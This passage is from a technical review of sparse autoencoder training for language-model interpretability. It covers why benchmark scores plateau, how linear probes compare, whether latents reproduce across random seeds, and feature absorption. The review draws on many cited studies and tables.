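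The feature frequencies help explain this result. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could learn hundreds of these rare features without much effect on explained variance or on any test that draws its examples from ordinary text. However, the data is simpler than real activations, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to the researchers' tests on language models.

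Automated interpretability does sample rare latents, but its scores may not reflect when they become more precise. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" can score highly even though it is too broad. SAEBench's test uses mostly random passages, which seldom contain "stop" in other phrases, so a latent like this could become more specific during training while its score stayed the same.

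Some downstream scores don't test the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the latents' activations. The score on RAVEL, which writes changed activations back into the model, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. If late training mainly improves the decoder directions, a flat probing score won't show the improvement.

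### Goodfire's comparison of training precisions

A standard benchmark failed to detect a large change in a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026) compared 11 ways of saving memory by storing numbers with fewer bits during training. The main experiment trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B.

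One of the recipes stored the optimizer's running averages, which set the size of each weight update, in 8 bits instead of 32. On the 113 probing tasks, this lowered the average AUROC by 0.0027. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056, so the drop was too small to distinguish from seed variation. There was no reliable difference on RAVEL either.

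But the error on the first token of each sequence was 23 times that of the full-precision SAEs. The SAEs had not trained on these tokens, whose activation vectors in Gemma are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones. The recipes differed little on another type of token that the SAEs had not seen, which has smaller activations than usual, so the first tokens caused problems because of their activations' size rather than their novelty. Rounding the running averages up or down at random, which preserves small changes on average, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level.

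A second experiment varied training length and width and used 8-bit averages throughout. The error column shows each SAE's error on the unusually large activations divided by its error on ordinary tokens.

| Training tokens | AUROC, 32,768 latents | Error ratio | AUROC, 524,288 latents | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 million | 0.785 | 8 | 0.778 | 270 |
| 227 million | 0.786 | 15 | 0.780 | 304 |
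| 455 million | 0.784 | 33 | 0.775 | 5,508 |
| 909 million | 0.785 | 147 | 0.781 | 2,286 |

The AUROCs of the 12 SAEs in this experiment differed by at most 0.017, while the smallest difference the test could detect was 0.028. Over the same runs, the error ratio varied 690-fold and mostly got worse with training. Lower error on ordinary tokens raises the ratio, but can explain only a small part of an 18-fold rise.

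These results show that a probing score can stay flat for almost a billion tokens while another property of the SAE changes a great deal, in this case for the worse. They don't show that longer training harms an SAE on ordinary text. The experiment had no full-precision runs of different lengths to compare, and the first token of a sequence is not a rare concept.

### Tasks that simple classifiers do better

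Researchers who have labelled examples of a concept can train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, directly on the activation vectors without an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simple baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, covering 113 classification datasets and using mainly Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the paper selects the method with the best validation score and measures it on test data. It does this once with five ordinary methods and once with those five plus classifiers built on SAE latents. The SAE classifiers had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

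The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was poor. They tested them with as few as two training examples, with heavily unbalanced classes, and with up to half the training labels wrong. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on the French translation, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

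Some apparent SAE wins came from weak baselines. When the SAE classifiers could use every token of a text but the ordinary classifiers could use only the last one, the SAEs won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. Letting the ordinary classifiers use every token too cut the SAEs' win rate to 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same on a safety task in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (wordings that try to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data, and the best single latent did worse. Classifiers using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but still did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

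In this case the SAEs had room to improve, but more training of the same kind may not have helped. When the DeepMind researchers continued training their SAEs on chat conversations, the best single latent became a much better detector. The reconstructions were also missing information. A probe trained on them scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. After the extra training on chats, the gap was 0.039.

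The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It also suggested that somewhat worse SAEs may be worth accepting if they cost much less to train. For someone who only needs a classifier for a known concept, a flat score is a reason to question whether to train an SAE at all.

### Random models and partly random SAEs

Part of a high score may be unrelated to what the studied model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the SAEs had similar automated interpretability and reconstruction scores whether or not the model had been trained. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave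 similar results.

A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens made each latent fire. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens. When an SAE's automated interpretability score plateaus, its latents could therefore be largely simple word detectors, and measuring the variety of tokens that activate them would help to show whether later training adds anything more abstract.

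Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions turn only slightly from their random start. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
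| Decoder directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on both downstream scores. Across the three layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The baselines are also only partly random. In one version, directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still lets them turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder trains freely.

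Chanin's control is stricter, with random weights throughout and about as many active latents as the trained SAE. It scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.858 for the trained SAE, and 0.694 against 0.790 on automated interpretability. Training improves both scores, but only by about 0.1. Single evaluations of an SAE of this width need to differ by roughly 0.012 to 0.016 to show a real change, so they can't detect changes smaller than about an eighth of the total gain from training.

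### Discovery instead of classification

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern only tasks in which people supply a concept, not tasks in which they want to find one. A probe needs labels, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled, such as an unexpected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of a health outcome.

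Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a different objection to the DeepMind study. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. If so, the study's result is weak evidence about an SAE's quality. Marks sees more promise for SAEs in cases where a model relies on an unwanted cue and researchers have no data that isolates it. They could identify the latents for the cue by inspecting them, and switch them off.

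One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a useful method should work on tasks people care about, and that the gap between SAEs and probes suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The researcher agreed that most of the attractive applications so far involve discovery. The DeepMind team itself discovered, through a latent that responded to question marks, that only the harmless examples in its dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect questions instead of harmful intent.

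Simpler methods can also make the kinds of discoveries SAEs are used for. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find mislabelled sentences and a punctuation clue that identified AI-written text, then found that ordinary classifiers revealed the same problems. Marks mentions that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, did well in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. It is plausible that SAEs are useful for discovery, but the claim needs comparisons as careful as those for classification. None of these replies shows that longer training leads to more discoveries.

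### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results on a few inexpensive checks. Several can be true of the same SAE.

| Check | Learning is over | The measure is too coarse | The task does not need an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the evaluation on one checkpoint | Noise is small compared with earlier gains | Noise is as large as any likely gain | Noise may be small |
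| Score a random SAE with the same L0 | It scores much lower | It may score nearly as high | It may score nearly as high |
| Train a simple classifier on the activations | It may do better or worse | It may do better or worse | It matches or beats every checkpoint |
| Measure error separately on rare and unusual tokens | Error is steady | Error may still change | Error may still change |
| Compare SAEs from different random starts | Agreement has levelled off | Agreement may still rise | Agreement may still rise |

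The SAEs in the last check need different random initializations, because early agreement between two SAEs with the same initialization comes mostly from that initialization. In the 2026 attribution-graph study, two SAEs that shared an initialization but saw the data in different orders became less alike with training, and their matched share fell to 0.300.

In Goodfire's experiment with 12 SAEs, two of the explanations seem to apply. The probing test could not detect gains below 0.028, and the error on large activations kept changing, which shows that training was still altering the SAEs. A probe on the original activations scored 0.926, about 0.14 more than the SAEs, so anyone with labels would do better to probe the activations directly. A researcher who needed only those 113 classifiers could have stopped at 114 million tokens or skipped the SAE. The flat score doesn't help a researcher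 looking for unexpected features decide when to stop.

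## What keeps improving after the reconstruction looks finished?

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents. Several studies have found that the latents of separate runs keep becoming more similar after the reconstruction error has flattened out. Whether this added similarity justifies further training depends on what a researcher wants to do with individual latents.

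### When a latent is the finding

A classifier that works is useful whichever latents it relies on. But suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires when users ask a language model to keep a secret, and concludes that the model represents secrecy. If a second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, has no such latent, the finding may depend as much on the random start as on the model. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

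A convincing description of a latent doesn't show that the latent will reappear in another SAE trained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes a latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its best match in a second SAE had an unrelated direction and fired on characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, but they found many other interpretable latents with no close partner in the other SAE.

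Reproducibility can also expose a problem that automated interpretability misses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Latents from the random copy could get high interpretability scores, much as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia, but few of them reappeared from one run to the next, whereas a large share of the latents from the real GPT-2 did.

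### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 7 in one run need not correspond to latent 7 in a run with a different random start. Researchers instead compare the latents' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

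In this invented example, each cell gives the similarity of two latents' decoder directions, followed by that of their encoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.35 |

A2's decoder direction is closer to B1's than to any other B latent's, but A1's is even closer to B1's, and each latent can have only one partner. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total similarity of 2.10, while any pairing that matches A2 with B1 gives at most 1.40. The encoder directions lead to the same pairing, with a total of 1.90.

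All three latents therefore have a consistent counterpart. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if both similarities are also at least 0.7. A1 passes, A2 fails because its encoder similarity is 0.65, and A3 fails because both its similarities are below 0.7. Counterpart agreement is 100%, but only a third of the latents are shared.

The one-to-one rule matters less in practice than it does here. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced it with a simple search for the nearest latent, they got almost the same matches.

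The baseline matters more. Even random directions have a nearest neighbour, and among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions its cosine similarity is typically a little below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

This is 0.09 for 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, but 0.33 for 1,000 latents in 128 dimensions. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be clear evidence of a relationship in the first case but no evidence in the second.

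### Agreement with the 500-million reference

Ghosh and colleagues applied the strict criterion by matching each SAE trained on less data to the one trained on 500 million activations. The table gives the percentage of latents that have a consistent counterpart and the percentage that are shared.

| Model and SAE | Counterpart, 5 million | Counterpart, 50 million | Shared, 5 million | Shared, 25 million | Shared, 50 million |
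|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6 | 83.5 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1 | 84.7 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2 | 69.4 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

For BatchTopK SAEs, the percentage of latents with a close match in the reference rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 between 25 and 50 million activations. Over the same range, the loss-recovered score and most of the downstream scores on Gemma-2-2B barely changed. At 50 million, more than half of the latents in every row still had no close match.

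Latents seem to settle into a rough direction early in training and reach their exact direction late. At 5 million activations, the matched decoder directions of the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.454, far above the random baseline but well below 0.7. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, the percentage of latents that passed a looser threshold of 0.3 rose from 34% to 66% and then 73% as the training data grew. The last doubling of data raised this percentage modestly but doubled the percentage that passed the 0.7 threshold.

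Latents that match only roughly can respond to unrelated things. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million activations responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the finished reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. A label chosen for a latent after 5 million activations may therefore not fit its counterpart in the reference SAE.

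### A shared start and a missing ceiling

The runs behind these percentages almost certainly began with the same initial weights, so the percentages probably do not measure agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With 16,384 latents and independent starts, the chance of two such matches in three pairs would be about one in 90 million.

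A shared starting point raises the scores. If the runs also saw the same stream of text, a second 500-million run would be nearly identical to the reference and score close to 100%, however much independent runs differed. Part of the rise towards the reference therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. The table does show how much an SAE's latents would still change if the same run had the full data. This is close to what someone deciding when to stop wants to know, but it doesn't show whether another laboratory would find the same latents.

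The same problem exists in public collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also don't report a comparison between two SAEs trained on 500 million activations with different seeds, which would give a ceiling for the smaller budgets. Paulo and Belrose provide the nearest substitute, using the same strict criterion on Pythia-160M. They found that two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but from different seeds, shared 42% of their latents. If the ceiling for Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs on that model were similar, 14.9% at 50 million activations would be about a third of the attainable level. This estimate is rough because Paulo and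 Belrose studied a different part of the model.

The ceiling also varies with the SAE design. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds. In one set with about 32 active latents per token, the average similarity of matched latents between seeds was 0.82 for ReLU, 0.78 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs. At the same percentage of shared latents, one design could therefore be nearly finished training while another is not.

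### Agreement that rises long after the loss is flat

Two other studies from 2026 do compare separate seeds, and they find an even wider gap between reconstruction and reproducibility. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* looks at SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Stopping when their reconstruction appeared to have converged could leave decoder directions that matched another run's hardly better than chance, with a similarity within 1.5% of the random baseline.

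A large dictionary has so many directions that sums of a few of them can approximate most vectors, and the encoder can learn to pick suitable ones. Korznikov and colleagues kept decoder directions close to their random starting values and still got SAEs that reproduced most of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore only weakly constrains the individual directions.

Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement in activity and function lagged behind. Two latents can have similar decoder directions but fire on different tokens. To know whether a finding will replicate, a researcher needs to compare the matched latents' activity on held-out text as well as their directions.

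*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) measured the delay in a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss of the TopK SAEs had levelled off by epoch 20. The average similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, at least 50 times as long, and levelled off at 0.73. The random baseline in the model's 128 dimensions is about 0.30, so training closed about 60% of the gap between random and perfect agreement.

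The lag may also explain why wide SAEs look unstable. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu compared dictionaries of different sizes, from 1.3 to 10 times the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. The wider SAEs needed more training, but agreement eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline at every size. This removed the threshold width beyond which SAEs had seemed to stop agreeing.

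A rise in agreement between seeds can also be temporary. When Liu's SAEs periodically gave dead latents new directions, the similarity between seeds rose sharply to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs without this step, plausibly because both runs reset their dead latents towards the same badly reconstructed activations. A rule that stopped training at peak agreement would have stopped at epoch 10, even though that agreement didn't survive further training.

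The exact delay probably doesn't apply to ordinary SAE training. Liu's small model has a limited set of possible inputs, and each epoch repeats the same data, whereas most large runs use each activation once. The order of events is more general, since Ghosh and colleagues saw the same order in three language models with fresh data.

### Latents that become simpler to compute

Another property that improves late concerns how the model itself produces a latent's activity. The evidence comes from an appendix to Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input entry by entry, with no further nonlinearity. The strength of any output direction is then a quadratic function of the layer's input $x$, and standard linear algebra splits it into separate terms:

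$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each $v_i$ is an input direction and $\lambda_i$ is its coefficient. If a few terms can reproduce a latent's activity, researchers can tell from the model's weights what makes the latent fire. Pearce and colleagues kept two terms per latent and measured the correlation between this approximation and the latent's real activations.

They trained five TopK SAEs on a 335-million-parameter model with bilinear layers, each for twice as long as the one before:

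| Relative training length | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Training 16 times longer raised loss recovered by 0.06 and more than tripled the correlation. Between the fourth and fifth SAEs, the error stayed at 0.15 and loss recovered rose by 0.01, but the correlation still rose by 0.07. In the SAEs with little training, the approximation fitted one group of latents well and another badly. This split disappeared with longer training. A latent's fit had little to do with how often it fired, so rare latents catching up does not fully explain the result.

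The five SAEs were separate runs, which avoids comparing a finished SAE with a checkpoint that has not been through learning-rate decay. But the result covers only one layer of one unusual model, and nobody has shown that latents with a high correlation are easier for people to understand. It does add a second kind of evidence that latents can change a lot while the error stays nearly flat, and this evidence doesn't depend on comparing seeds.

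### Would any length of training bring full agreement?

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. As the total amount of data grows, the encoder and decoder directions of the two SAEs converge, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

- Both runs have the same design, preprocessing and loss, and the activations they train on have the same distribution.
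- The average loss on each training sample approaches the true average loss for every setting of the weights.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All the solutions with the lowest true loss contain the same latents, again apart from their order.

Random sampling makes the first two conditions reasonable. Farthest-point sampling violates the first because it favours unusually long vectors. The third condition is doubtful because an SAE's loss has many local minima, and training can settle in any of them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. The fourth condition, identifiability, is the most doubtful because very different dictionaries may fit the activations equally well.

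None of the conditions involves the random seed, so if they all held, two long runs with different seeds would come to agree as well. Comparisons between seeds therefore test the conditions. Gerasimov and colleagues made the largest such comparison, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent, they calculated the share of other SAEs that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

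About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues then varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Training on 10 billion tokens, 20 times the length of a SAEBench run, instead of 1 billion reduced the unstable share by only about two percentage points.

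A shortage of examples can't easily explain the remaining 8%. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, but still on 0.18% of tokens on average. At that rate, a latent would have about 18 million examples to learn from in 10 billion tokens.

The geometry of the unstable latents suggests a better explanation. Their directions occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, and those dimensions were largely the same from run to run. If many features lie in one plane, different sets of directions within it can rebuild the same vectors about equally well. The loss is then nearly the same for each set, and which one the SAE learns depends on the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the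 other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself.

This is a failure of identifiability, which more training of the same kind would not fix. The experiment shows that shared planes are enough to produce unstable latents, but it does not prove that they cause every unstable latent in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose reached a similar conclusion by adding seeds. Longer training increased the overlap between their SAEs, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any other. The share of unmatched latents fell as they added seeds, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

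Separately trained SAEs can agree on features when the features are identifiable. An earlier version of *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) reports that suitable design and training choices can make SAEs highly consistent across runs. On artificial data with known features, the similarity between runs also tracked how well the SAEs recovered those features.

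The choice of design affects agreement more than a tenfold increase in training length does. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for SAEs of the same width on the same layer, with roughly 60 active latents per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
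| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The least accurate design in the table is the most reproducible, so reproducibility would be a poor sole target. Two SAEs can also agree on the same faulty latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B more reproducible by tying each latent's encoder pattern to its decoder direction, which reduces the number of equivalent solutions that training can reach.

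For many purposes the unstable latents hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. But a researcher whose finding rests on a single latent needs to know whether it is stable, and only a second run can test that directly.

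Several runs can also produce a more reproducible dictionary than one long run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. It scored higher than the standard SAE on automated interpretability (0.850 against 0.818) and sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly worse on SCR and TPP. Some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests that lowering the loss can itself make latents less reproducible.

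## How can a lower loss come with worse features?

The dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one that matches the studied model's features. On artificial data with known features, SAEs with wrong latents have reached a lower loss than the true features allow at the same sparsity. There is much less evidence on whether longer training makes real SAEs worse in this way.

### Why one merged latent costs less than two

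Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by a direction $p$ and the word "short" by a direction $c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation vector is $p + c$, while other words starting with S give just $p$. The dictionary a person would want has one latent that writes $p$ and another that writes $c$. Both fire on "short" with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$, is 2.

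The second latent could instead write the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. With an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs $p + c$ exactly, so the "starts with S" latent can stay off. The penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and nothing changes for the other words. Both dictionaries have two latents and no reconstruction error, so the merged one has the lower loss. But its "starts with S" latent now has an exception that someone reading the latent's examples would be unlikely to notice.

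This is feature absorption, and it can happen gradually. Let the specific latent write $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ is the share of the general feature that it has taken over. The general latent then needs an activation of only $1 - \delta$ on "short". The penalty is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. Even an SAE that had found the correct dictionary could therefore lower its loss by moving away from it.

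Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a similar result. Their proof penalises activations without counting the lengths of the directions, so the saving is larger:

| Share taken over, $\delta$ | General latent's activation on "short" | Penalty counting lengths | Penalty in the 2024 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

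They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial vectors built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer one's latent. The common feature was present on 25% of inputs and the rarer one on 5%, so, by the formula above, absorption cuts the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27.

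Absorption can also happen when the dependence is imperfect. When the rarer feature came with the common one 95% of the time, the common feature's latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Designs without a sparsity penalty have the same problem. In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption frees a place among the active latents that another latent can use to reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a small BatchTopK SAE.

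### First letters in real language models

To look for absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect a word's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs that also detected first letters. One latent in layer 3 detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1. But the latent did not fire on "short", although the classifier detected the S.

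A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the classifier's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off had little effect, which showed that the latent had taken over first-letter information the model used.

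Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. They probably underestimated how common it is, because they counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), absorption was much more common in sparser SAEs. TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 40 absorbed the first letter on 22 to 32% of the test tokens that a classifier got right. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

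### One latent for every activation vector

With enough latents, merging can go much further than pairs. If the decoder offset is zero and the reconstruction is exact, the triangle inequality sets a lower limit on the penalty:

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2 = \lVert x \rVert_2$$

A single latent that points exactly along $x$ reaches this limit. For 50 perpendicular features of strength 1, separate latents have a total penalty of 50, while one merged latent has a penalty of about 7.1.

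An SAE with unlimited width could therefore reconstruct every activation vector at the lowest possible L1 penalty by giving each one its own latent, an extreme case that Karvonen and colleagues mention. This dictionary would have a lower standard loss than any dictionary of separate features, even though it would explain nothing.

Real SAEs are far too narrow to give every combination of features its own latent. 20 features that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations. An SAE has to reuse most of its latents across many contexts, and can give separate latents only to combinations so common that this lowers the loss more than using those latents elsewhere. Limited width therefore helps keep latents general, which fits the finding that wider SAEs tend to show more absorption.

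### When L0 is too low

An SAE can also mix two features when neither implies the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs that can activate fewer latents than there are features present.

Mixing correlated features into one latent can lower the reconstruction error. Suppose feature A is present on 40% of all tokens but on 60% of tokens with feature B, and the SAE has room to activate only B's latent on those tokens. The decoder offset already supplies the average amount of A, 0.4. If B's latent writes only B, the average squared error in A's direction is 0.28. If it also writes 0.2 of A, the error falls to 0.24. If A were present on only 20% of tokens with B, writing −0.2 of A would be best, lowering the error from 0.20 to 0.16.

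Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on data they built from five features, with an average of two present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all took on some of its direction. When they made the correlations negative, the latents took on a negative amount of that direction instead. In an SAE trained on a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

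A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. With L0 set to 5, every latent in the trained SAE mixed features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. The trained SAE's error was therefore 44% lower at the same sparsity, which is how researchers normally compare SAEs. With L0 set to 18, some latents were also mixed, but many of the others were still correct.

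Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. They measured how strongly each activation vector aligns with every latent's direction, ranked the results, and took the value at a fixed rank far below the latents that should be active. In a dictionary without mixing, this value should be close to zero, because most latents are unrelated to any given token. In the 50-feature test, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. On this layer and two others, one of them in Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing scores peaked near the L0 below which the value rose sharply. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

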